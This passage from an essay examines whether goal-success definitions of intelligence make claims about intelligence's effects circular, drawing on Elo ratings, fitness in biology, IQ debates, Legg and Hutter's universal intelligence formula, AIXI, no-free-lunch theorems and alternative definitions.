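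The commenter also alluded to an old story about the physicist Enrico Fermi and General Leslie Groves, who directed the American atomic bomb project. In the usual version, Groves defines a great general as one who has won five major battles in a row, and guesses that about three in a hundred generals qualify. Fermi answers that if the armies are evenly matched, one general in 32, or about three in a hundred, would win five in a row by chance alone. Groves's great generals have won in the past by definition, but his figures give no reason to expect them to win again.

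Yvain suggested looking for other evidence, such as what other generals thought of the man's tactics, how well he played chess and war games, and his grades at West Point. Top marks in tactics from before the war could not have been influenced by his victories, so they would make skill more likely and support a specific explanation, that he won because he understood tactics. Another commenter recommended writing down predictions in advance. Before a battle, a general could describe how he expects the enemy to move and how he will respond. If events match a detailed plan, luck is much less plausible than it is when he explains his victory afterwards.

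### What chess ratings predict

Chess organisations have a well-tested way of measuring an ability by results alone. The physicist Arpad Elo designed it, and American chess players adopted it around 1960. Each player has a number, the rating, and nobody examines the player's memory, calculation or style to work it out. Before a game, the system uses the difference between the two ratings to compute each player's expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

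expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 76 points.

After the game, each rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score. If the largest change is 20 points, the stronger player in this example gains 20 × (1 − 0.76) = 4.8 points by winning and loses 15.2 by losing. If a player keeps scoring better than expected, their rating therefore rises until their expected scores match their actual ones.

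"Players with higher ratings have had better results" is close to a tautology, because a rating summarizes past results, adjusted for the strength of the opponents. But the expected score is a prediction about future games. If Anna is rated 200 points above Boris, and Boris 200 points above Carla, then Anna is 400 points above Carla, and the formula gives her an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, against Carla, even if the two have never played. The definition of a rating doesn't guarantee that she will score close to that.

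Such predictions would fail in a game where Anna always beats Boris, Boris always beats Carla, and Carla always beats Anna, a cycle like the one in rock paper scissors. If each pair plays equally often, every player wins half their games, and the three ratings stay roughly equal. The formula therefore predicts an even contest each time, although anyone who had watched a few games could name the winner. No single number per player can capture this pattern. Ratings work in chess because players who beat strong opponents usually beat weaker ones too, which is a fact about chess and its players.

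Elo's system is a partial answer to XiXiDu. An expected score of 0.76 estimates the size of an advantage using a measure of success, without any theory of how good players think. But the estimate requires that the players have already played each other or common opponents. A chess program that has never played has no rating, however intelligent its makers think it is. The ratings also apply only to chess.

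Even within chess, a losing player can't learn from ratings what she should practise. If she asks her coach why she lost and he answers that her opponent is rated 200 points higher, she learns only that the loss was not very surprising. It would help her more to hear that she exchanges her good pieces too early or runs short of time.

### "Survival of the fittest"

Biologists have faced the charge of circular explanation for much longer. Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and Darwin adopted it. Critics objected that if the fittest organisms are by definition those that survive and reproduce, the phrase means only that survivors survive, and natural selection explains nothing.

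The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty answered this in their 1979 paper *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*. A propensity is a disposition that comes in degrees of probability, such as a loaded die's tendency to land on six. Mills and Beatty proposed that an organism's fitness is its propensity to leave offspring in a particular environment, measured by the expected number of offspring. An animal with an equal chance of leaving two or four offspring has an expected number of three, even if a falling tree kills it before it leaves any. In another of their examples, lightning kills one of two identical twins standing in a forest, and the other goes on to have a family. The twins were equally fit, so the survivor's success was luck. On this view, a fit organism can fail to reproduce, just as a skilled general can lose a battle.

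On the propensity view, "fitter organisms tend to leave more offspring" is still true by definition, but "dark moths are fitter than pale moths in woods blackened by soot" is an empirical claim. Biologists explained the dark moths' success by camouflage, because birds overlooked them on dark bark. Calling the moths fitter adds only that their success wasn't due to chance. A biologist can compare a moth's colour with the bark without counting its offspring, and can predict that pale moths will become common again when the air is cleaner, as they did in Britain.

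Like a chess rating, an expected number of offspring can mislead. Suppose every insect of one type leaves six offspring in a good year and none in a bad year, and good and bad years are equally common. The expected number is three, but the type dies out in the first bad year, while a type that leaves two offspring every year survives. Beatty later acknowledged difficulties of this kind. How well a single number summarises reproductive success depends on how offspring are distributed, which biologists have to find out by observation.

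Bruiger equates intelligence, in biological terms, with the ability to survive. He calls all living things "tautologically successful", and therefore intelligent, which comes close to the old circular reasoning. But if intelligence is an ability to survive, being alive doesn't show that an organism has it. A dodo living in 1600, just after sailors had reached Mauritius, was alive, but its prospects were poor.

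### Intelligence as a description or a cause

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about intelligence tests. Michael Howe opened it in 1988 with an article in the *British Journal of Psychology*, "Intelligence as an explanation". Ten years later, in *Can IQ change?*, he favoured the view that "intelligence" is just an abstract noun for the state of being intelligent over the view that it is an inherent and largely unchangeable mental quality that causes people to be intelligent. His book *IQ in Question*, from the same period, accepts that IQ is real but attributes the belief in an underlying quality to poor science and faulty reasoning, according to the publisher's description.

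Much of Howe's evidence in 1998 was that IQ scores change. He reported that adopted children's average IQ can be around 20 points above that of their biological parents and siblings, and that missing school affects scores. Most people's scores stay much the same from year to year, but Howe did not think this showed that scores cannot change, because people's telephone numbers also tend to stay the same and can still be changed.

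Large changes in IQ scores are a good argument against the belief that IQ is fixed, but weak support for the view that intelligence is only a description. Muscular strength changes with training but still explains why one person can lift a sack that another cannot. If schooling raises children's scores, it may do so by improving an ability that then helps them elsewhere. Howe claimed only that large changes would be consistent with his view.

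Howe's discussion of music suggests a better argument. A committed young player needs about 3,000 hours of instruction and practice to reach Grade Eight, the top grade of the British music examinations, and Howe put professional standards at around 10,000 hours. If we say "She plays well because she has practised for 3,000 hours", we could confirm the hours from a diary without hearing her play, but if we say "She plays well because she is musical", our only evidence may be her playing. But this doesn't show that ability is irrelevant, because two children who have practised for the same number of hours may play very differently.

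Sternberg replied to Howe in the same journal in 1988, in "Explaining away intelligence". His research from the 1970s onwards suggests that one way to meet Howe's challenge is to break test performance down into mental steps. *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* describes how Sternberg began with analogies from intelligence tests. To answer "doctor is to patient as lawyer is to what?", a person has to take in what the words mean (encoding), work out how doctors relate to patients (inference), see what doctors and lawyers have in common (mapping), and find the word that relates to "lawyer" in the same way (application). Further steps are comparing the available answers, justifying an imperfect one and preparing to respond.

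Suppose one person solves analogies better than another because she infers relations more accurately. This explanation identifies a part of the process that researchers can look for in other tasks or try to train, rather than just repeating that she is good at analogies. That is progress, much as isolating morphine helped explain why opium causes sleep, but it only explains success on reasoning tests. Researchers would need separate evidence to show that accurate inference also helps a person run a farm or win an election.

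Other psychologists have been content with a description. Humphreys (1994), *Intelligence From the Standpoint of a (Pragmatic) Behaviorist*, defines intelligence as the size of a person's intellectual repertoire at a particular time, and relies on researchers' consensus to decide what counts as intellectual. Vocabulary size is a similar description. If someone knows 30 of 40 words picked at random from a dictionary, we can expect them to know about three-quarters of the rest. Saying that someone knew a word because she has a large vocabulary does little to explain how she learned it, but her large vocabulary is a good reason to expect her to know the next one. The subtitle of one reply to Humphreys, Ceci (1994), *Education, Achievement, and General Intelligence*, is a question about what had happened to "the Psycho in Psychometrics".

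*Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, from the American Federation of Teachers, also treats intelligence as a description, comparing it to health. It argues that neither is an essence that causes things, though intelligence test scores do predict school grades and job performance. Prediction alone would not make intelligence a cause, since a falling barometer predicts storms without causing them.

A disposition such as health can explain an outcome to a limited extent. A surgeon who says that a patient recovered quickly because he was healthy implies that the recovery was not a fluke, and that he would probably recover well from a similar operation. But she hasn't said whether his heart, lungs or immune system made the difference, so we can't tell from her explanation how another patient could recover as quickly, or how this one would cope with a tropical disease. Similarly, if we know only that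 an agent has a general ability to achieve goals, we can expect more success in conditions like those in which it has succeeded before, but we don't know what produces the ability, how to increase it, or which new conditions would defeat it. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, hopes to characterise intelligence by behaviour while preserving the notion's explanatory value. A behavioural account can preserve the surgeon's kind of explanation, but it needs help from psychology or engineering to answer these further questions.

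Several unrelated things may help people achieve their goals. Mackintosh lists things people call intelligent or stupid, including a pianist's performance, a footballer's foul, a tactless remark and a baby's discovery of a hidden toy. He doubts that they all involve the same mental process, and adds that even if they do, this is "surely not true by definition". Similarly, opium, alcohol and a dull lecture can all send people to sleep, but a chemist would find no dormitive virtue common to all three.

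## The broad definition made precise: success averaged over many environments

If all we know about an agent is that it is generally good at achieving goals, we can't tell which new conditions would make it fail. Legg and Hutter made their one-line definition less vague by turning it into a formula that specifies which environments count and how much each one counts. The broad definition is most likely to be informative in this form, because we can work out exactly what follows from calling an agent intelligent.

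### The formula

In the formal theory, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward for a correct guess is keeping the coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

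Every agent has the same goal, to collect as much reward as possible. This goal covers many different tasks because an environment can reward anything, such as winning at chess or solving a puzzle. The goal in the ordinary sense is therefore part of the environment. The agent's body is also part of the environment, since the agent only sends instructions to it. Strong arms don't raise an agent's score in the formal theory, although they seem to count under the one-line definition.

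The score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, averaging over any chance events. It lies between 0 and 1, because the theory admits only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1.
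- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight.
- Σ (capital sigma) means that we add up the weighted rewards for all the environments that a computer could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

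A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and then gives 58. This rule is more complex than adding 2 each time, so the weights favour agents that expect 10.

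A complex environment can still be easy, because it could contain many interacting causes and effects and yet give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. No one can calculate an agent's exact score, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that describes an environment. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and leave practical tests to later work.

### Luck, specialists and simple learners

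An agent can be intelligent under this formula and still fail, just as a fit animal can die without offspring. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, and a player who says no loses it. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player will have learned to say yes, but the questioner intends to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A much less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern may say no and survive.

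Legg and Hutter call "yes" the more intelligent answer, even though it is fatal. The formula generally gives the same result, because a game with a hidden trap at the thirteenth note usually takes a longer program to describe than the same game without the trap, and so has less weight.

The formula also separates general ability from specialised skill. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would have a very low score, because chess is only one environment among many and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that records which action has worked best after each observation and usually repeats it. This program would play chess terribly, but it could exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

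They then consider improvements to the basic program. One version remembers the last two rounds instead of one, so it can discover that some environments reward only alternating between two actions. Another also looks two rewards ahead. It does better on a playground slide where an agent receives a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing and a large reward for sliding down. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding earns about five times as much reward as resting twice, but an agent that considers only the next reward will mostly stay at the bottom.

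These comparisons are informative because the definition doesn't guarantee that looking further ahead raises an agent's average reward. Legg and Hutter argue only in outline that looking further ahead helps, and such improvements can also have drawbacks. For example, an agent that distinguishes more situations needs more experience to learn what to do in each, and may lose rewards meanwhile. Researchers can discover such effects because the formula measures success without assuming how the agent achieves it.

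The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that such a machine would be intelligent if it did well enough across enough environments, however inefficient it was. They also admit that they don't know how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, so some learning programs might do comparatively well.

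### Two agents in three environments

A small example shows what a score reveals about an agent's success. Suppose only three environments exist, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits:

| Environment | Complexity K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Third | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The scores are

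Υ(A) = 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.4 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.575

Υ(B) = 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.7 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.5375.

A is the more intelligent agent by this measure. To say that the agent with the higher score does better on average is a tautology, provided that the average uses these weights. The claim that it does better in a particular environment is not a tautology, and it is false in the second and third environments, where B does better.

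Suppose you must bet on one of the agents without knowing which environment they will enter. A is the better bet if the probabilities of the three environments are proportional to their weights. If all three are equally likely, B is better, with an expected success of 0.7 compared with 0.5 for A. You can't determine the better bet from the scores alone, because they don't show how likely each environment is.

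A score close to the maximum is more useful. In this example no agent can score more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875. If agent C scores 0.8, it is 0.075 below that maximum. Even if it lost all 0.075 in the first environment, which has a weight of 1/2, its reward there would be only 0.15 below the maximum reward of 1. C therefore earns at least 0.85 in the first environment and, similarly, at least 0.7 in the second and 0.4 in the third. A's score of 0.575 guarantees a reward of at least 0.4 in the first environment and nothing in the other two. The guarantees are weaker in the full theory, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. Still, Legg and Hutter can reasonably claim that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments.

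The score is much less informative about complex environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing agents, objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The exact cut-off will vary with the reference machine, but there must be one, because the weights of infinitely many environments add up to no more than 1.

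A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text. A program that simulated a business negotiation or a hospital ward would presumably be far longer, so an agent could fail at either with no noticeable effect on its score. Anyone using the score to predict success in such places has to add the claim that agents which do well in simple environments also do well in these.

### The choice of reference machine

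The length of a program depends on the language in which someone writes it. A language designed for drawing may have a one-word command for a circle, while another language needs several lines. Suppose we replace the reference machine in the example with one on which the third environment has a 1-bit program and the first has a 3-bit program. This reverses the weights, and the scores become

Υ(A) = 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.4 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.3125

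Υ(B) = 1/8 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.6875.

B is now much more intelligent than A, although both agents behave exactly as before.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other with the help of a translating program, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the complexity of every environment. Ten extra bits hardly matter when we are measuring the complexity of a million-bit program, but each bit halves an environment's weight, so ten bits can reduce that weight by a factor of about a thousand.

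Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, how large the difference can be when nothing restricts the choice of machine. They used AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, which Hutter had designed to have the highest possible score. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

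One of their proofs adds a trap environment. It gives no further reward to an agent that starts with the same action as AIXI, but gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that starts with any other action. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999, even if it behaves foolishly afterwards. The ordinary environments keep a thousandth of their former weight, which has the same effect as making each of their programs about ten bits longer.

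Leike and Hutter use a similar method to show that an agent that does nothing can get arbitrarily close to the top score. They choose a reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives no further reward once the agent acts.

Changing the machine AIXI bases its own expectations on can also ruin its performance. AIXI can start almost certain that any departure from some fixed policy will end all rewards. It then follows the policy as long as this brings reasonably high rewards, and never finds out that departing from it wouldn't end them. In a game that rewards correct predictions of a sequence of zeros and ones, such an AIXI might keep to a policy that gets every third digit right, although tossing a coin would get half of them right.

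Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine. Their results don't refute Legg and Hutter's hope about simple machines, because Leike and Hutter designed their machines to cause problems and call them unnatural. But they knew of no satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. An earlier attempt to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another failed because no stable weighting exists. Requiring that a machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine doesn't help either, since someone still has to choose the standard.

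So "AIXI is the most intelligent agent" is true by construction if AIXI and the formula use the same machine. How well AIXI would do in a particular world depends on whether the machine's short programs describe worlds like that one.

### No free lunch

If all problems are weighted equally, no search method is better than any other on average, as Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They considered searches among a finite number of places, each with a value. A search method examines one new place at a time, using what it has already found to choose the next. Averaged over every possible way of assigning values to places, all methods find equally good values after the same number of steps. A method that always heads downhill finds peaks as successfully as one that climbs, and neither does better than searching at random.

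To see why in a small case, suppose Ruth and Tom are looking for berries, and each has time to check two of three bushes. Two bushes stand side by side, and the third is across a stream. They both start with the same bush in the pair. If it has berries, Ruth tries the bush beside it, and if not, she crosses the stream. Tom crosses the stream if the first bush has berries and tries the one beside it if not.

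Each bush either has berries or doesn't, so there are eight possible arrangements. Ruth finds more berries than Tom in two of them:

- Both neighbouring bushes have berries and the far one has none.
- Only the far bush has berries.

Tom finds more than Ruth in another two:

- The first bush and the far bush have berries, and the one next door has none.
- Only the bush next door has berries.

They do equally well in the remaining four. Averaged over all eight arrangements, each of them finds one bush with berries.

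Ruth's method looks more sensible because neighbouring bushes share the same soil and sunlight. The neighbours are alike in both arrangements that favour her and different in both that favour Tom. If neighbouring bushes usually are alike, Ruth will find more berries. Someone who knew only the two methods could not have predicted her advantage, because it depends on neighbouring bushes being alike.

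Wolpert and Macready generalise this by showing that a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is likely to be used on. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. They suggest that years of research have produced methods that fit the kinds of map researchers are interested in.

Some critics of Legg and Hutter argued that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied, correctly, that the theorem doesn't apply to their formula, because the formula gives environments unequal weights. Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that even when every problem in a set is equally likely, all methods perform equally well on average only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that if the set contains a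 problem, it also contains every problem made by shuffling the same values among the places. For example, a set that includes a problem with berries on two neighbouring bushes but none across the stream must also include one with berries on the first bush and across the stream but none on the second bush. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the sets of problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

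When the weights are unequal, one method can be better than another, but the inequality alone doesn't determine which. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that he never claimed all problems are equally likely, and that showing they aren't doesn't by itself justify a method. For instance, if neighbouring bushes compete for water so that one usually thrives at the other's expense, the arrangements are not equally likely, but Tom's method is the better one. Wolpert also argues that attempts to refute the theorem with algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that K comes from, simply assume a particular distribution of problems. Legg and Hutter's weights do the same. Occam's razor is a reasonable guide to the world, but people have to learn that from experience.

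The theorem applies even to judging methods by their record. Scientists often compare methods by testing each on data they held back, then choosing the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert imagines a scientist who runs the same tests but chooses the method with the *most* errors. On average over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as the others. So even whether past success at a task predicts success at the same kind of task depends on what the world is like.

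This is a weak reason to doubt any particular claim. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer the perverse procedure, and he traces the worry to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who asked what justifies inferring the future from the past. Everyone who expects bread to be nourishing tomorrow assumes that the future will resemble the past in some way. If the effect claim needed only a world regular enough to learn from, the theorem would not undermine it.

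But the effect claim also rests on an assumption about which environments are real or likely, and no definition of intelligence can supply it. Greater cognitive ability improves success where there are patterns that a weaker mind would miss and where finding them is worth the effort. Ruth does better than Tom by using one obvious regularity. A botanist who spent an hour thinking about soil chemistry would do better than Ruth only if the bushes followed some subtler pattern and the botanist still had time to pick the berries.

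### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

In many cases we know the environment well. Yudkowsky described one in his 2008 essay "Belief in Intelligence", which asks what we can expect to observe if we believe that somebody is intelligent. He imagined Kasparov playing Mr. G, a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either of them, the one that looks best to him. His belief that Kasparov is the better player may therefore seem to have no content.

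Yudkowsky answers that the belief is about the result. He expects the game to end in one of the huge number of positions in which Kasparov has won, though he can't say which. Kasparov has lost or drawn in a huge number of other positions, and any of those would count against the prediction. The more confident Yudkowsky is that Kasparov is the better player, the more probability he gives to a win. Elo ratings can be used to make the same kind of forecast numerically.

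Yudkowsky can make this forecast without knowing how Kasparov thinks, but it depends on two other pieces of knowledge.

First, Yudkowsky has to know what Kasparov is trying to do. If Kasparov had secretly agreed to let Mr. G win, his skill would make a loss more likely, since he would know how to lose convincingly. An observer who knew only that Kasparov was very good at achieving his goals would not know which result to expect.

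Second, Yudkowsky needs evidence of Kasparov's skill, which in practice means his past games. The general's four earlier wins were the same kind of evidence for predicting his fifth battle.

The evidence also has to come from a similar environment. Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. The two had similar records under the usual rules, so to predict how each would cope with new ones, we would have to know something about how they play, such as whether they can learn, or have seen how they handled other changes.

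### Environments that punish the smarter agent

Some environments might reward an agent for being less intelligent. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed this with a reader of his 2020 report "AGI safety from first principles". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of tasks.) Ngo had paraphrased Legg and Hutter's definition as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. The reader asked whether, leaving luck aside, the definition allows greater intelligence to be bad for an agent. The thirteenth note isn't an example of this, because "yes" was the best bet on the evidence and the player was unlucky.

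Ngo gave two examples of environments in which intelligence could be bad. One contains Omega, an all-knowing being from philosophers' thought experiments, who penalises every smart agent. The other contains several facts that each reverse the best course of action, and each takes more intelligence to discover than the last. An agent that discovers the first but not the second may do worse than one that discovers neither.

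The reader gave a numerical example of the second case. Suppose a simple thinker chooses an option worth 10, a more sophisticated one chooses an option worth −10, and a still more sophisticated one chooses an option worth 20. If all environments were like this, Legg and Hutter's definition would rank the simple thinker above the middle one, although the middle one reasons better. Under this definition, greater intelligence can never be harmful across all environments, because a thinker that did worse across them would count as less intelligent. The reader thought that being smarter probably does lead to better outcomes, but wanted a definition that left this as an empirical hypothesis.

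Ngo agreed with this interpretation but did not consider it a serious problem. He thought extra memory or computing power could reduce success across all environments only if somebody had chosen the environments in a very contrived way, or if the change had made the agent think badly. In the first case he would use a wider set of environments, and in the second he would accept that more of a usually valuable trait had made the agent less intelligent.

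His first answer has the problem that Leike and Hutter found with reference machines, because we need some standard for deciding which sets of environments are contrived. His second answer is consistent, but it no longer uses "intelligence" for the trait that most people want to know about. If an agent with twice the memory does worse everywhere, we can say that "more memory made it less intelligent" or that "greater cognitive ability made it less successful". The facts are the same, but only the second description sounds like evidence against the effect claim.

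The reader agreed that Omega is too contrived to matter much, and thought the same of a world where people should expect the opposite of whatever has happened before. Dealings between agents are a more realistic example, because someone who can prove that they are not very clever may be easier to trust. A club might prefer a treasurer who couldn't falsify the accounts without getting caught, so a brilliant accountant who wanted the job would be rejected for being brilliant. The reader found it odd to say that the duller candidate is smarter on some deeper level. An accountant who could convincingly pretend to be dull would be smarter on either definition.

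By the end, Ngo and the reader both preferred a definition based on cognitive processes such as planning and abstraction. Ngo thought it would be more useful for understanding AI even if it ranked every possible agent exactly as Legg and Hutter's does. The reader cared most about cases where the two rankings differ, because there the agent that thinks better is not the one that does better.

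## Definitions that separate thinking from resources, tools and luck

Someone who receives a billion dollars can achieve far more of their goals, in almost any country or line of work, without becoming more intelligent. The blog post *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* uses this example to criticise Legg and Hutter's one-line definition. Physical strength, good looks, charisma and powerful friends also help people get what they want, and we don't usually call them intelligence either. Another post, *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, makes a similar point about authority. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept his government as legitimate, regardless of how intelligent he is.

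A reader of the first post replied that Legg and Hutter's formula already ignores money, because it treats a bank balance, like an agent's body, as part of the environment. The post's author answered that strength and charisma seem to belong to a person as much as intelligence does, since all three depend on the body, but accepted that the formula works given its assumptions.

The author wanted to keep money and intelligence apart because money mostly helps people carry out their plans, whereas intelligence also helps them choose plans that serve their values. Well-meaning people with a harmful plan would do more harm with a billion dollars, but might notice their mistake if they could think better.

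Several researchers have proposed definitions of intelligence that exclude money and physical strength. The more a definition still refers to success, the more it makes claims about the effects of intelligence true by definition.

### McCarthy's "computational part"

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", stays closest to the broad definition. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Under this definition, a billion dollars isn't part of its owner's intelligence, because money isn't computation.

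This definition makes part of the claim about effects a tautology. If the computational part of an agent's ability to achieve goals improves and everything else stays the same, the agent must get better at achieving them, because a change that didn't help would not count as an improvement. But an agent with better computation may still lose to a richer or stronger one. The definition also doesn't specify which kinds of computation help. McCarthy admitted that researchers could not yet say in general which procedures they wanted to call intelligent.

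He had been more cautious in his earlier note *Defining intelligence* (1983), where he described an intelligent entity as good at understanding its situation and at deciding what to do, given its goals. He wrote that successful action may demonstrate understanding but "isn't identical with it". By this account, a general who understood a battle perfectly could still lose it.

McCarthy's definition also requires us to know what an agent's goals are. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, took up this problem in a 2016 commentary, which the notes *Rich Sutton* summarise. He borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that having a goal depends partly on the observer. The people who live in a house can best understand its thermostat as having the goal of keeping the house at 20 °C, but a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. For Sutton, a goal-seeking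 system is one that is more usefully understood through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

If observers can choose which goals to attribute to a person, they can protect a claim about the effects of intelligence from any evidence. When a clever candidate fails a job interview, they can always say that she never really wanted the job. To test the claim, they have to settle on her goal before seeing the result.

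### Results for the resources used

McCarthy's definition doesn't separate good methods from fast hardware. He complained that chess programs made up for poor understanding with enormous amounts of computation, but his definition still counts that computation as intelligence. Yudkowsky's definition treats computing power as a resource, like money.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering the future towards outcomes the agent prefers, as Deep Blue steered chess games towards positions it had won. "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from bees, which build only hives, and beavers, which build only dams. A human engineer can study hives and dams and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes human engineers from natural selection, which also produces excellent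 designs in many domains but takes far longer.

He likes to measure optimization in bits, according to what share of possible outcomes are at least as good as the one an agent achieved. If that share is one in 1,024, the agent has achieved 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Each extra bit halves the share.

A rare outcome can be easy to produce, as a reader showed in a comment on Yudkowsky's earlier post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. Suppose a program has to print ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings meet that goal, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Printing a pleasant song as a sound file of the same length scores fewer bits, because many more strings meet the goal, although writing a song is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because we immediately think of a short program that does it. Someone who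 could only try strings at random would find it harder than the song.

Dividing results by resources doesn't separate intelligence from resources. Suppose a charity's results grow with the square root of its budget, so that it achieves 10 units with $100 and 100 units with $10,000. Its results per dollar fall from 0.1 to 0.01. By this measure, the same staff are a tenth as intelligent when they have the larger budget.

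Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving". His actual aim was to compare agents with the same resources, and he accepted that this might not rank every pair. If one program plays better chess with a second per move and another plays better with an hour, neither is more intelligent at chess.

On this version, "the more intelligent agent achieves more with the same resources" is a tautology, whereas on a narrow definition, equal resources are the condition that makes the claim about effects interesting. Whether the more intelligent agent also wins when resources are unequal is still an empirical question, and sometimes it doesn't. Yudkowsky considers natural selection far less intelligent than human engineers, but it has had 3.85 billion years and has produced the housefly, which no engineer can yet build. He thinks engineers with as much time and as many experiments would do overwhelmingly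 better, which is plausible but hard to test.

Measuring efficiency doesn't exclude luck either. A lottery player who picks the right six numbers out of 49 has hit a target of about one in 14 million, or nearly 24 bits, for the price of a ticket, so she would count as highly intelligent. To avoid this, we have to measure what she could expect to achieve over many draws, as in Legg and Hutter's formula.

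### Capacity, prediction and belief

Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, specify the processes by which a goal must be achieved. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" through perception and thought. They define artificial intelligence the same way, except that the system uses computational algorithms. They prefer this to Legg and Hutter's definition, which doesn't require new goals, mention maximal capacity or specify the processes that produce success.

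"Maximal" separates ability from effort, since people don't always use the ability they have. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity, so differences in intelligence account for about 20% of the variation in engagement. "Novel" separates ability from practice. Gignac and Szodorai would measure intelligence by giving people an unfamiliar standard task with answers that experts agree on.

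This definition still refers to success, so it makes "more intelligent people can do better at unfamiliar tasks that require thought" true by definition. But most of life consists of familiar tasks that people do with ordinary effort, and whether more intelligent people do better at those is an empirical question. A system trained on every task an office needs could also be useful without being very intelligent in this sense. In 2024, Gignac and Szodorai thought the evidence about AI systems pointed more to achievement and expertise than to intelligence.

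Intelligence can also be defined as the ability to predict. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six kinds of definition using criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted scientific concepts to be exact, fruitful, simple and reasonably close to ordinary usage. Defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres, for example, would be exact and simple but far from ordinary usage. Chen sees many strengths in the predictive definition but objects that it doesn't adequately explain how predictions lead to actions and benefits. His Extended Predictive Hypothesis therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

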